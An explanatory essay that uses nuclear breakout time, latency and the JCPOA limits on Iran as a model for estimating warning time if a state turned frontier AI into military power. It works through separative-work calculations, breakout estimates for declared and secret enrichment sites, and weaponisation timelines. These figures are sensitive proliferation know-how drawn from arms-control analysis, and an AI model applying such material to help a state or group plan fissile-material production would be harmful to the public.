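# Nuclear breakout time and latency as models for AI military warning time

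## Breakout, latency and warning: the basic ideas

Breakout time is the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade fissile material for one nuclear weapon after deciding to do so. Diplomats and intelligence agencies use the figure to judge how much notice they would have of a new nuclear power. Negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), aimed for a breakout time of at least a year. Nuclear latency, a related idea, is the technical ability of a state without nuclear weapons to build them, whether or not it intends to.

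Both ideas concern a technology with civilian uses that a government could turn to military ones. Artificial intelligence is also such a technology, and it raises the same practical question. If a rival state decided today to turn its AI into decisive military power, how long would others have to notice and act? Decisive here means enough to impose its will on another major power before that power could restore the balance. Specialists are far from an answer. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, reports interviews with senior national security figures and found nobody who was confident of predicting how AI would change relations between states. The nuclear field at least has a way of posing the question.

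### Fissile material and enrichment

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from fission. A neutron splits a heavy atomic nucleus, which releases more neutrons that split other nuclei. Fissile material is material whose nuclei split when struck by neutrons of any energy, including slow ones. The two fissile isotopes that matter most for weapons are uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a state must separate it chemically from the spent fuel, a process called reprocessing. The dispute with Iran has mostly been about uranium.

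Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is not fissile. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so enrichment plants separate them by their small difference in mass. Engineers turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feed it into a centrifuge, a tall cylinder that spins very fast. The heavier molecules drift towards the wall, leaving the gas near the axis very slightly richer in uranium-235. Operators therefore connect many centrifuges into cascades, in which each stage passes its richer gas on to the next.

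Fuel for nuclear power plants usually contains 3 to 5% uranium-235. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, sets the boundary between low and high enriched uranium at 20%. Weapons-grade uranium is normally enriched to about 90% or more. According to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020), the equipment that enriches uranium to 5% can also enrich it to 90%, depending only on how the operators run it.

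A stock of reactor fuel is already a long way towards a bomb, although its low enrichment percentage makes it look far off. Take 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, of which seven are uranium-235. To reach 3.5%, a plant must remove 800 of the other atoms. Reaching 20% means removing another 165, then about 23 more to reach 60%, and about four more to reach 90%. This count is only a rough guide to the work involved, and it ignores the uranium-235 that real plants lose along the way. Albright and Burkhard (2022), in *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero*, estimated that Iran could take its 60% stock to 90% within a few weeks, using only a few of its advanced cascades. The title reflects their further judgement that a state could make an explosive device from the 60% material without enriching it further.

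The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out the manufacture of a nuclear explosive. This is 25 kg of uranium-235 contained in high enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium. Both figures allow for losses in processing.

The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* describes producing this material as arguably the most difficult and resource-intensive step towards a weapon. A state needs a large industrial plant, years of experience with unreliable machines and a supply of uranium. The remaining steps can go much faster if the state has prepared. The IAEA estimates that turning high enriched uranium metal into finished weapon components would take seven to ten days, on the strong assumption that the state has already built every facility, tested the processes and assembled the non-nuclear parts. The estimate is three to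 twelve months if the state starts from low enriched uranium, and most of the extra time is for enrichment.

### The treaty and the inspectors

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other members agree not to make nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea withdrew in 2003. LobeLog's *An Acceptable Nuclear Deal With Iran* points out that the treaty bars states such as Iran from making nuclear weapons but not from owning enrichment plants. A member can therefore acquire most of what it needs to produce fissile material without breaking the treaty.

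The IAEA checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. It applied these checks, known as safeguards, in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. In most non-nuclear states, inspectors look for diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared plants, and material or activities that the state has hidden entirely. The agency cannot physically stop a violation, but its Board of Governors can refer a case to the UN Security Council. It deters violations through the risk of early detection, and how early detection needs to be depends on how other governments would respond.

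### Frontier AI: training, compute and weights

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which can write software, solve mathematical problems and carry out long tasks. Developers train these models by running vast amounts of text and other data through a neural network and repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it, called model weights, to improve its outputs. The trained model is stored as a file of weights, so anyone who copies the file has the model. Running a model, known as inference, means loading the weights onto chips that calculate a response to each request.

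Training and inference both require compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. Pruet and colleagues put the compute behind the largest current models at more than ten billion times that behind the largest models of 2010. They roughly estimated that there were more than five million AI chips in the United States. Since 2024, developers have also used compute to let a finished model reason for longer before it answers. With more reasoning, a model can complete some tasks it would otherwise fail. An outsider who tested a model with little compute could therefore underestimate what a state with large data centres could do with the same model.

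The largest obstacle to turning better AI models into decisive military power is a rival's secure second strike, which is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with nuclear weapons. Missile submarines usually provide this ability, because an attacker would have to find them before it could destroy them. A state with superior drones or cyber operations might win battles against such a rival and still be open to nuclear retaliation.

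Pruet and colleagues describe how AI could weaken that guarantee. Suppose that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing technology progress ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made advances that would have taken a century at the old pace, while navies were still bringing into service submarines designed for the old conditions. The scenario is only an illustration, and they concede that very few measurements exist of AI's effect on science. But it shows why anyone estimating warning time has to specify which capability they mean, because a model that speeds up sensor research could arrive many years before a working network that tracks submarines.

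### The warning-time inequality

"Breakout" has a legal sense, a state's departure from its treaty commitments, and a technical one. Iran Watch's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* describes the technical sense as a state reaching nuclear weapons capability as a fait accompli, before diplomacy or force can stop it. For other states to have a chance of stopping it, the following must hold:

breakout time > detection time + decision time + response time

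Detection time runs from the start of the breakout until rivals find out. Decision time covers checking the evidence and agreeing what to do, and response time lasts until the chosen action takes effect. Warning time is what remains of breakout time after detection, so the condition can be rewritten:

warning time = breakout time − detection time

warning time > decision time + response time

In the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* (2015), Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, estimated that Iran would need about nine months to break out with 6,500 first-generation centrifuges and natural uranium as feed. He also estimated that inspectors would notice within about two weeks at worst if Iran did not conceal the work. If it did, they would depend on environmental samples, and the first results would take at least two months and confirmation at least another month.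 We assume, purely for illustration, that governments need four months to decide and three months to make their response effective.

| Months | Open breakout | Concealed breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout time | 9 | 9 |
| Detection time | 0.5 | 3 |
| Warning time | 8.5 | 6 |
| Decision plus response time | 7 | 7 |
| Margin | +1.5 | −1 |

The breakout time is nine months in both columns, but the response arrives in time in one case and a month late in the other. A government that publishes only the breakout time leaves out the number that determines whether the response will arrive in time.

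During the Iran negotiations, experts disagreed most about the assumed seven months. Hayden, Heinonen and Takeyh (2015), in *The Iran Time Bomb*, doubted that even a year would be enough. They expected months to pass before the US director of national intelligence was confident enough to bring the president a case for action. According to the excerpt in Daily Alert, Washington would then have to convince the other parties, including Russia and China, which had vetoes. The Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, took the opposite view in 2015. It argued that enrichment on the necessary scale would be brazen, that detection would probably be quick, and that the United States and Israel probably had extensive plans ready.

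Much of this disagreement arises because people have different responses in mind. Robert Einhorn, a former US negotiator, argued in Brookings' *Deterring an Iranian Nuclear Breakout* (2015) that a year was more than enough to exhaust diplomacy and economic pressure before turning to force. A government willing to bomb at once needs far less time. If deciding and responding together took one month, both columns of the table would show a comfortable margin.

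When breakout time falls to weeks, detecting a breakout can take as long as the breakout itself. The Crisis Group quoted an unnamed senior US diplomat who warned that Iran's breakout time was approaching the "margin of error" because inspectors visited in person only about once a week. Visits a week apart could leave no warning of a one-week breakout. NTI's *Eric Brewer on the Iranian Nuclear Program’s Entry Into Dangerous New Territory* summarises a proposal for daily IAEA visits, which would add several days of warning without removing any centrifuges.

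The principle is older than the Iran dispute. Since 1978, a clause of US law, *42 USC 2160*, has required that decisions on American consent to the reprocessing of certain spent fuel abroad give "foremost consideration" to whether Washington would learn of a diversion well before the other state could make an explosive device from the material. The IAEA has used a looser rule. According to *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the agency's detection time should roughly match the time a state needs to convert the material into weapon components. That may be enough to deter a state that fears exposure, but it leaves little or no time to intervene, since the agency may detect the diversion just as the components are ready. Greenberg (2019), in *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the “Timely Warning” Standard*, describes nearly twenty years of "systematic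 dismantling" of the stricter American standard. The GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, found the executive branch's reading of that standard legally permissible.

For AI, detection may be the hardest term to estimate. Pruet and colleagues suggest that advances inside a small data centre could be essentially impossible for an adversary to see. They note that science has until now needed people, which has slowed military research and made it partly visible.

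They also give a reason to care about warning time even if nobody uses it. A state that believes it has time to respond has less reason to strike first. If AI's benefits arrive gradually, a trailing state loses more by attacking the leader than by waiting. If they arrive abruptly and bring a decisive advantage, an early attack becomes more tempting.

### Three different questions

Breakout time is a period that starts with a decision a state may never make, while latency is a standing condition. Brewer (2026), in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, treats latency as a spectrum of technologies and skills. He puts a country with a uranium mine and a research reactor near the bottom, and one with large enrichment plants, expertise in the relevant explosives and suitable missiles near the top. Many countries have some latency and show no sign of wanting a bomb. A low-latency state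 may have no meaningful breakout time, because it has no enrichment plant.

Whether a state will decide to build a weapon is a separate, political question. When IAEA analysts map the routes by which a state could acquire a significant quantity, they make no judgement about its intent. The distinction matters for estimating risk because the chance that a state breaks out successfully over a given period is the chance that it tries multiplied by the chance that, if it tries, others fail to stop it. Breakout time directly affects the chance that others fail. It may also affect the chance that the state tries, since a state that expects to be caught in time has less reason to, but it is no substitute for estimating that chance.

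The time needed to produce fissile material is also sometimes confused with the time needed to build a weapon. Air University's *Re-evaluating Decision Timelines and the 'Imminent Threat' Standard*, a research prompt from the US Air Force, asserts without evidence that latent states can assemble deliverable weapons in "weeks or days". For Iran, that was the estimate for the fissile material alone. The diplomat whom the Crisis Group quoted cited outside reports that a weapon might take a year or two.

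Iran's recent history shows how much the answers to the three questions can differ. By July 2024 the US secretary of state estimated that its breakout time was probably one to two weeks. Its latency was high, and its intermittent conflict with two nuclear-armed adversaries gave it about as strong a motive to build a bomb as a government could have. Yet Brewer finds that Iran's leaders did not rush to build one. They quietly advanced their work on weaponisation while trying to lower tensions abroad, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked the nuclear programme anyway.

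## How breakout time is calculated, and why the Iran deal aimed at one year

Heinonen's nine-month estimate, like most published breakout times, came from a short calculation. An analyst decides how much weapons-grade uranium the state needs and what material it would start from, works out how much enrichment work that would take, and divides by the amount of work the state's centrifuges can do in a year. In the talks that led to the 2015 deal, American negotiators started with a breakout time of one year and worked backward to find limits on centrifuges and uranium that would produce it.

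### From kilograms to months

The usual target is one significant quantity, 25 kg of uranium-235. At 90% enrichment that means 25 ÷ 0.9 = 27.8 kg of uranium, or about 40 kg of uranium hexafluoride gas (UF6). The 25 kg figure is a convention. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* points out that real weapons vary considerably in how much fissile material they contain. *Uranium*, a chapter in the Harvard Belfer Center's guide to the deal, calls the quantity "somewhat arbitrary" because Iran could in theory build a device with less. If 20 kg were enough, a state starting from natural uranium would finish about a fifth sooner.

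An enrichment plant splits its feed into two streams, the enriched product and a depleted leftover called tails. Uranium is neither created nor lost, so two balances hold. Write F, P and T for the masses of feed, product and tails, and x for the fraction of uranium-235 in each:

F = P + T

F·x(F) = P·x(P) + T·x(T)

Together they give the feed a plant needs for a given product:

F = P × (x(P) − x(T)) ÷ (x(F) − x(T))

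The effort is harder to define, because it depends both on how much uranium the plant handles and on how far it changes the mixture. Engineers use the separative work unit (SWU), which rests on a "value function":

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises towards either pure isotope, so a high value means the material is well separated. One pass through a centrifuge shifts the concentration by an amount proportional to x(1 − x), which is tiny when uranium-235 is scarce. Physicists defined V so that a given machine does the same amount of work wherever it stands in the plant. That requires the second derivative of V to equal 1 ÷ [x²(1 − x)²], and the formula above is the solution whose value and slope are both zero at x = ½.

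Separative work is the total value of what comes out minus the value of what went in:

SWU = P·V(x(P)) + T·V(x(T)) − F·V(x(F))

Making 27.8 kg of 90% enriched uranium from natural uranium, which is 0.711% uranium-235, with tails at 0.3%, requires 27.8 × 0.897 ÷ 0.00411 = 6,067 kg of feed and leaves 6,039 kg of tails. The value function gives V(0.90) = 1.758 for the product, V(0.003) = 5.771 for the tails and V(0.00711) = 4.869 for the feed. Multiplying each by its mass, then adding the product and tails and subtracting the feed, gives 49 + 34,856 − 29,541, or about 5,360 SWU.

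The last step is to divide the enrichment work required by the centrifuges' annual output. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran’s Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016), Iran's first-generation centrifuge, the IR-1, delivers roughly 0.9 to 1.0 SWU a year. The deal let Iran enrich with 5,060 of them, for a total of 4,550 to 5,060 SWU a year. Breakout from natural uranium alone would take between 12.7 and 14.1 months.

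As an outside check, Heinonen's Washington Institute fact sheet puts the work at about 5,000 SWU, using 27 kg of uranium instead of 27.8. The formula gives 5,200 SWU for 27 kg, and slightly different tails would account for the remaining difference. The operator can choose the tails. Leaving them at 0.4% instead of 0.3% cuts the work for one significant quantity to about 4,740 SWU but raises the feed to 8,000 kg, which a state with plenty of natural uranium and little time would accept.

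### Why most of the work comes early

The same formula gives how much of the 5,360 SWU a state has already done when its uranium reaches a given enrichment level. The table assumes that the plant eventually strips all its tails to 0.3%.

| Enrichment | Uranium needed at this level for one significant quantity | Work already done | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 6,067 kg | 0 SWU | 0% |
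| 3.67% (reactor fuel) | 740 kg | 3,450 SWU | 64% |
| 20% | 127 kg | 4,850 SWU | 90% |
| 60% | 42 kg | 5,240 SWU | 98% |
| 90% | 27.8 kg | 5,360 SWU | 100% |

As in the example of 1,000 atoms, nearly all the unwanted uranium-238 is removed in the first stage, so the plant has far less material to handle afterward. Each pass also raises the enrichment more, because the factor x(1 − x) is more than 20 times larger at 20% enrichment than in natural uranium.

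A state can shorten the final stage further by leaving more uranium-235 in the tails. If it holds uranium at 60% and accepts tails at 20%, it needs 27.8 × 0.70 ÷ 0.40 = 48.7 kg of feed, compared with 42 kg in the table. The values are V(0.60) = 0.081 and V(0.20) = 0.832, so the work is 48.9 + 17.3 − 3.9, or about 62 SWU. The deal's 5,060 old centrifuges could in principle do that in five days, not counting the time to reconnect them.

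*Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2015) describes a stock of enriched uranium as "stored enrichment work", a phrase from the physicists Frank von Hippel and Alex Glaser. It estimates that one significant quantity requires roughly 1,000 kg of low-enriched uranium. This is consistent with the table's figure of 740 kg of uranium, which makes about 1,090 kg of UF6 gas. Before the deal, Iran held about 7,600 kg of low-enriched UF6.

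### The limits that produced a year

In mid-2015 Iran had about 18,500 IR-1 centrifuges and 1,000 of the more powerful IR-2m installed, though only about 9,900 IR-1s were enriching uranium. Officials put its breakout time at two to three months. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* cites US officials' estimate that compliance with the deal raised this to a year, and notes that both figures apparently assume Iran would use its declared plants.

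The full text of the deal is annexed to UN Security Council *Resolution 2231* (2015). Iran agreed to keep 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges enriching uranium at its main plant, Natanz, in no more than 30 cascades, and to enrich to no more than 3.67%. It would hold no more than 300 kg of UF6 at that level, or the equivalent in other chemical forms. It would sell any surplus abroad in exchange for natural uranium, or dilute it to the natural level.

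Three hundred kilograms of gas contains about 203 kg of uranium and 7.4 kg of uranium-235, less than a third of a significant quantity. Iran would have to enrich the rest from natural uranium. By the formula, using the whole stock saves about 940 SWU and leaves 4,420. If each machine produced 0.9 to 1.0 SWU a year, 5,060 IR-1s would need 10.5 to 11.6 months to finish. This estimate leaves out breakdowns and the time to rearrange the cascades. With those included, the official "about a year" looks reasonable.

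Neither limit would have achieved this alone. If Iran had kept only 5,060 centrifuges but held enough low-enriched uranium for a whole bomb, it would have needed about 1,920 more SWU, which the centrifuges could have supplied in less than five months if they ran well. If it had given up its stock but kept all its installed centrifuges, it could have enriched enough uranium for a bomb in about two and a half months.

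Other provisions kept Iran from adding capacity quickly. Iran could not enrich uranium or keep nuclear material at Fordow, its second enrichment plant. Another 1,044 IR-1s stayed there in six cascades. Two spun without uranium, in preparation for making medical and industrial isotopes, and four stood idle. Iran could test a few types of advanced centrifuge with uranium, but had to mix the enriched and depleted output back together so that no enriched uranium accumulated. It stored the surplus machines from both plants at Natanz under continuous IAEA monitoring.

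The negotiators also had to limit plutonium production, since a quick route to a plutonium bomb would have made the uranium figure meaningless. Iran was building a heavy-water reactor at Arak that would have run on natural uranium, a design well suited to producing weapons-grade plutonium. Under the deal, Iran would remove the reactor vessel, fill its openings with concrete, and rebuild the reactor to a new design that was limited to 20 megawatts and would not produce weapons-grade plutonium in normal operation. All spent fuel would leave the country, and Iran would not reprocess any.

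Most of these commitments had an end date, counted from Implementation Day, 16 January 2016.

| Commitment | Length | Scheduled end |
|---|---|---|
| 5,060 IR-1s enriching at Natanz; restricted research on advanced centrifuges | 10 years | January 2026 |
| Enrichment to 3.67% at most; 300 kg stock; no enrichment at Fordow | 15 years | January 2031 |
| No reprocessing; no work with uranium or plutonium metal | 15 years | January 2031 |
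| IAEA surveillance of centrifuge rotors and bellows | 20 years | January 2036 |
| IAEA monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years | January 2041 |
| Spent fuel from the new Arak reactor leaves Iran | Life of the reactor | None |

### Why a year

The deal does not mention a twelve-month breakout time. Brewer explains in *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* that twelve months was an American negotiating objective and one of the US government's main selling points at home. President Obama gave the public reason in an April 2015 interview with NPR, the US public radio network. He said that if Iran expelled the inspectors and went for a bomb, "we'd have over a year to respond" (BTPM, 2015).

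The steps in that response help explain the one-year target. Heinonen allowed up to two weeks for inspectors to notice an open violation, and another one or two weeks for the IAEA's board to take formal action such as referring the case to the Security Council. Under snapback, the deal's procedure for restoring sanctions, a joint commission of the parties then had 15 days to resolve a complaint. Foreign ministers had another 15 days, during which an advisory panel could also give an opinion, and the commission had up to five days to consider it. The complaining government could then notify the Security Council, which had 30 days to vote.

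That makes 65 days if nobody agrees to an extension. Adding four weeks for detection and the board's action brings the total to about three months. For a concealed violation, with Heinonen's three months for collecting and confirming environmental samples, the total is about five and a half months. Before the deal, when Iran's breakout time was two to three months, UN sanctions would have returned at about the time Iran finished, or well after. With a breakout time of twelve months, they would have returned with nine months left, or six and a half if the violation was concealed. Sanctions take some of that time to hurt, and if they fail, a government needs the rest to prepare a military strike.

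The voting rule mattered as much as the timetable. The council would vote on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief, and if it failed to pass one within 30 days, the old sanctions would return. The United States could bring them back by vetoing the resolution, without persuading Russia or China. For UN sanctions, this largely answered the worry about vetoes that Hayden, Heinonen and Takeyh had raised. But Iran declared in the same text that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop carrying out its own commitments, so the first serious penalty might also have ended the inspections that made the warning possible.

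The IAEA sets itself timeliness goals for detecting the diversion of a significant quantity of nuclear material. The standard goals are one month for unirradiated high enriched uranium or separated plutonium, three months for high enriched uranium or plutonium in spent fuel, and one year for low enriched or natural uranium. The agency bases these goals on its estimates of how long a prepared state would need to turn each material into weapon components. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reports that the agency may accept longer detection times in a state where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

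For the uranium the deal allowed Iran to hold, the IAEA's ordinary detection goal was one year, which is the longest delay the agency accepts before it detects a diversion. Washington also wanted a breakout time of one year, meaning that Iran would need at least that long to break out. Inspectors who only just met the ordinary goal might therefore have given no warning at all, so the deal added a long-term IAEA presence, electronic seals and instruments that measure enrichment levels as the plant runs. A year of breakout time would give close to a year of warning only if these measures worked.

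If they did work, a year was probably more than necessary. Brewer sees "nothing magical" about it, and thinks that with the deal's monitoring in place the United States would almost certainly detect an attempt and have time to respond even if breakout took only months. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* set a much lower danger threshold of about four weeks. With the stockpile still capped at 300 kg, Iran would need about 58,000 SWU a year to break out that fast, more than eleven times what the deal allowed. The right number between four weeks and a year depends on the monitoring and on which response a government has in mind. Twelve months was chosen partly because it was easy to explain to Congress.

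### The dispute over the number

Critics of the one-year estimate disputed its assumptions rather than its arithmetic. The best-known challenge came from the Institute for Science and International Security, the Washington research group that David Albright heads. In August 2015 the group estimated that breakout would take twelve months only if Iran left its IR-2m centrifuges in storage. If Iran reinstalled them during a breakout, which the group considered likely, the time would fall to seven months.

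The formula supports this. In production cascades, each IR-2m delivered about 3.7 SWU a year, so 1,000 of them would add about 3,700 SWU a year to the roughly 5,000 from the IR-1s. If all the centrifuges ran from the first day, Iran would finish the remaining 4,420 SWU in a little over six months. Reinstallation would add some weeks, bringing the total close to seven months.

Seven months is therefore the better estimate of how fast Iran could have broken out if it used everything it owned. This reduces warning by less than the loss of five months suggests, because the machines were under continuous monitoring, and moving a thousand of them back into the hall would have given inspectors about as clear a signal as they could receive. On the earlier count, an open breakout of seven months still leaves four months after UN sanctions return. A concealed one would leave six weeks, but Iran could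 hardly have concealed a breakout that required moving those machines.

The storage provision had a longer-term drawback. When the United States and Iran discussed reviving the deal, *Iran's Short Breakout Time Under JCPOA 2.0* (2022), from the Washington security institute JINSA, estimated that breakout time on the original terms would be only 4.8 to 6.5 months, because Iran by then had a larger number of advanced centrifuges and would again store them instead of destroying them or shipping them out.

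A second argument was about how well the centrifuges performed. In early 2015 Heinonen calculated that 6,500 IR-1s and 500 kg of low-enriched gas would give Iran a breakout time of seven to eight months. The FPRI article reports a calculation by Albright's institute that gave a year for 6,000 IR-1s and the same 500 kg. The small difference in the number of machines cannot explain a gap of four or five months. If each machine delivers 1 SWU a year, the formula gives nearly eight months for the second case. For breakout to take twelve months, each would have to deliver only about 0.65 SWU a year.

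The gap between the estimates probably comes from different assumptions about how well the plant would run. The official estimate used the IR-1's observed output, which was several times lower than its theoretical capacity, and assumed the existing cascades, which Iran had arranged for making reactor fuel. Some outside experts cited in *Uranium* thought Iran could take a few months off the year with steps such as running the centrifuges better or reconnecting them for high enrichment. But Iran had never produced weapons-grade uranium, and a government about to risk war would have to allow for unforeseen faults. Albright's group, the Institute for Science and International Security, later published its estimates as ranges. *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks* (2020) gave 3.8 months for February 2020, with a range of 3.1 to 4.6 months.

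The group also warned that exemptions from the 300 kg cap on Iran's uranium stock might become substantial. Heinonen similarly worried about "creep-out", in which Iran would let its inventory grow a little at a time, and he pointed out that it had already exceeded the level set in the 2013 interim agreement. Every extra 100 kg of gas would have saved Iran about 315 SWU and shortened the breakout time by more than three weeks. Disputes over residues stuck in pipes or fuel scrap could therefore affect the warning time by a month.

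### How the year was to shrink

The limits on centrifuges were to loosen first. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* said the agreed limits for years 11 to 13 would keep Iran's overall enrichment capacity the same. The confidential plan containing those limits, which the Associated Press obtained in July 2016, contradicted this. Iran intended to replace its IR-1s with 2,500 to 3,500 IR-2m or IR-4 machines by the end of year 13 (fewer if they performed well), for a total capacity of about 12,500 SWU a year.

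Albright's group, which had also seen the plan, added one production cascade each of the newer IR-6 and IR-8 and calculated a capacity of 14,567 SWU a year. That is about three times the starting capacity, so the group divided twelve months by three to get a breakout time of four months. A year earlier, before it saw the details, it had estimated six. The group admitted that such simple scaling can underestimate breakout times, but the full formula gives a similar result, 3.6 months. Iran also had an incentive to exceed the forecast capacity, because the plan never required it to use fewer than 2,500 machines, however good they became. An improved centrifuge delivering 6 SWU a year would have raised the main plant's capacity to 15,000 SWU a year.

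Obama had conceded the general point before the deal was signed. In the transcript in Iran Watch's *President Obama's NPR Interview on the Iran Nuclear Framework*, he described a "more relevant fear" that by year 13, 14 or 15, Iran would have advanced centrifuges and "the breakout times would have shrunk almost down to zero". John Boehner, the Republican speaker of the House, was among those who took this remark as proof that the deal was weak, and the State Department soon retreated from it, as the Times of Israel's *Washington walks back ‘near-zero’ Iran breakout time comment* reported.

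Obama was too pessimistic about year 13, if the leaked plan is a guide, but roughly right about the years after it. Iran intended to expand its enrichment capacity to as much as 100,000 SWU a year. That is about what it would need to make one year's fuel for Bushehr, its only power reactor, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement*. Starting from a 300 kg stock of low-enriched uranium, a plant of that size could do the remaining 4,420 SWU of work needed for a bomb in 16 days. After year 15, with no cap on the stock, it could start with enough low-enriched uranium for a full bomb and need a week. Any country that enriches fuel for even one large reactor could break out about as quickly. The deal's preface foresaw Iran's programme becoming a commercial one, so the deal accepted that breakout time would eventually be very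 short.

Whether this makes the deal a bad one depends on what it is compared with. In his Senate testimony, *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, Albright (2015) doubted that the United States would have as much leverage over Iran in ten or fifteen years as it had in 2015. He noted that ten years after its 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea had renounced the agreement and was building nuclear weapons. *Uranium* instead compares the deal with having no deal, in which case Iran could have added centrifuges and enlarged its uranium stockpile at once, and its breakout time might have fallen to weeks or days much sooner. On that view, the deal delayed this by ten to fifteen years, and its value depended on how governments used the time.

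The schedule was never completed. The United States announced its withdrawal from the deal in May 2018, and the Congressional Research Service reports that from July 2019, IAEA inspectors verified that Iran was exceeding the limits.

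## What breakout time leaves out: building the weapon, secret sites and intent

Iran's breakout time was a year until it began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019. By March 2022, Iran might have needed as little as one week, according to a State Department official's estimate cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026). The estimate stayed near a week for more than three years, and as far as outsiders can tell, Iran did not build a bomb.

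The one-week estimate covered only the time needed to produce the fissile material. The time needed to build the weapon, the use of secret sites and the decision to go ahead can each change the warning time by more than the disputed assumptions about centrifuge performance did.

### Building the weapon

Weaponisation time is the additional time a state needs to turn fissile material into a working weapon, and then into one it can deliver. The state converts enriched uranium gas to metal, makes the metal into components and combines them with conventional explosives and electronics. For a missile warhead, it must also make the device small enough to fit on the missile and sturdy enough to survive the flight.

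Estimates of the time needed to build a weapon range from months to more than a year, partly because analysts use different end points. US estimates for Iran cover the time needed to produce a device suitable for a test explosion, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022). The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Iran nuclear monitor* says that fitting a warhead to a missile could take several months to a year. It adds that a crude device made directly from 60% uranium would be far too big for a missile and would deter almost nobody.

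Estimates also depend on how much the state has done in advance. Engineers can work on the non-nuclear parts while the centrifuges are still running, so the two times do not simply add up:

time to a weapon = the longer of (breakout time, preparation time) + final assembly time

In October 2013 Wendy Sherman, then a US under secretary of state, told senators that Iran would need as much as a year to produce a weapon, but only two to three months to produce the material for it. On those figures, weapons work was the bottleneck. Suppose preparation took ten months, alongside enrichment, and final assembly took two more, for her total of twelve. Raising breakout time from three months to twelve, as the 2015 deal did, would raise the time to a weapon from twelve months to only fourteen. If Iran had already finished its preparations, the same change would raise it from five months to fourteen.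 Limits on enrichment therefore add the most time when a state has already done its weapons work.

Outsiders do not know how much of that work Iran has done. US intelligence agencies believe it abandoned a coordinated weapons programme in 2003. According to the Arms Control Association's *Background and Status of Iran's Nuclear Program*, the agencies also believe Iran had developed technologies that would let it start a weapons effort fairly quickly if it chose to. Israel and some outside experts believe Iran secretly continued important parts of the old programme.

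### Secret sites

Analysts calculate published breakout times from the centrifuges a state has declared. A state could instead produce weapons material at secret sites, which is called sneak-out. The Congressional Research Service considers this the more likely route for Iran, because the IAEA would almost certainly detect an attempt at a known plant. Published breakout times therefore describe a route that a careful government would probably avoid.

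Iraq before 1991 is a hard case for breakout time. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre, Tuwaitha, to check research reactor fuel. Iraq had declared no enrichment plant, so an analyst would have had no centrifuge output from which to calculate a breakout time. But thousands of Iraqis were working on a secret enrichment programme, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors did not enter. Their main method used calutrons, which separate uranium isotopes by sending a beam of ions through a magnetic field that bends the lighter isotope more sharply. The United States had used calutrons in the Second World War and then dropped them as inefficient, and few Western analysts expected anyone to revive them.

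Inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, when they had much wider powers and help from a defector. Iraq had made only small amounts of enriched uranium by then, none of it weapons-grade. Its leaders had also started on a faster route after invading Kuwait in August 1990, when they ordered a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from the reactor fuel that the IAEA was inspecting. The bombing that began in January 1991 stopped the work before Iraq had a weapon.

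Governments responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to undeclared places. Iran applied it under the 2015 deal, but in February 2021 it stopped applying the protocol and the deal's other extra monitoring measures. After that, the IAEA could not track how many centrifuges Iran was making.

James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, had warned about sneak-out during the negotiations. In *Beware of an Iranian Atomic "Sneak-Out"* (2014), he called Iran's interest in secret sites "entirely rational" because the IAEA was so good at monitoring declared ones. He wanted American negotiators to put transparency first and compromise more on the number of centrifuges.

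He was right that counting declared centrifuges reveals little about hidden ones. But limits on declared uranium do constrain sneak-out, because a secret plant can be much smaller if it starts with enriched material. A hidden hall with 170 of Iran's IR-2m centrifuges, each delivering 3.7 SWU a year, would deliver about 630 SWU a year. Starting from natural uranium, it would need about eight and a half years to do the 5,360 SWU of work for one bomb. If Iran diverted 60% uranium to it, the remaining work would be about 62 SWU and could take about five weeks. The deal allowed Iran only a small stock of uranium enriched to 3.67%, so any secret programme would have had to be large or slow.

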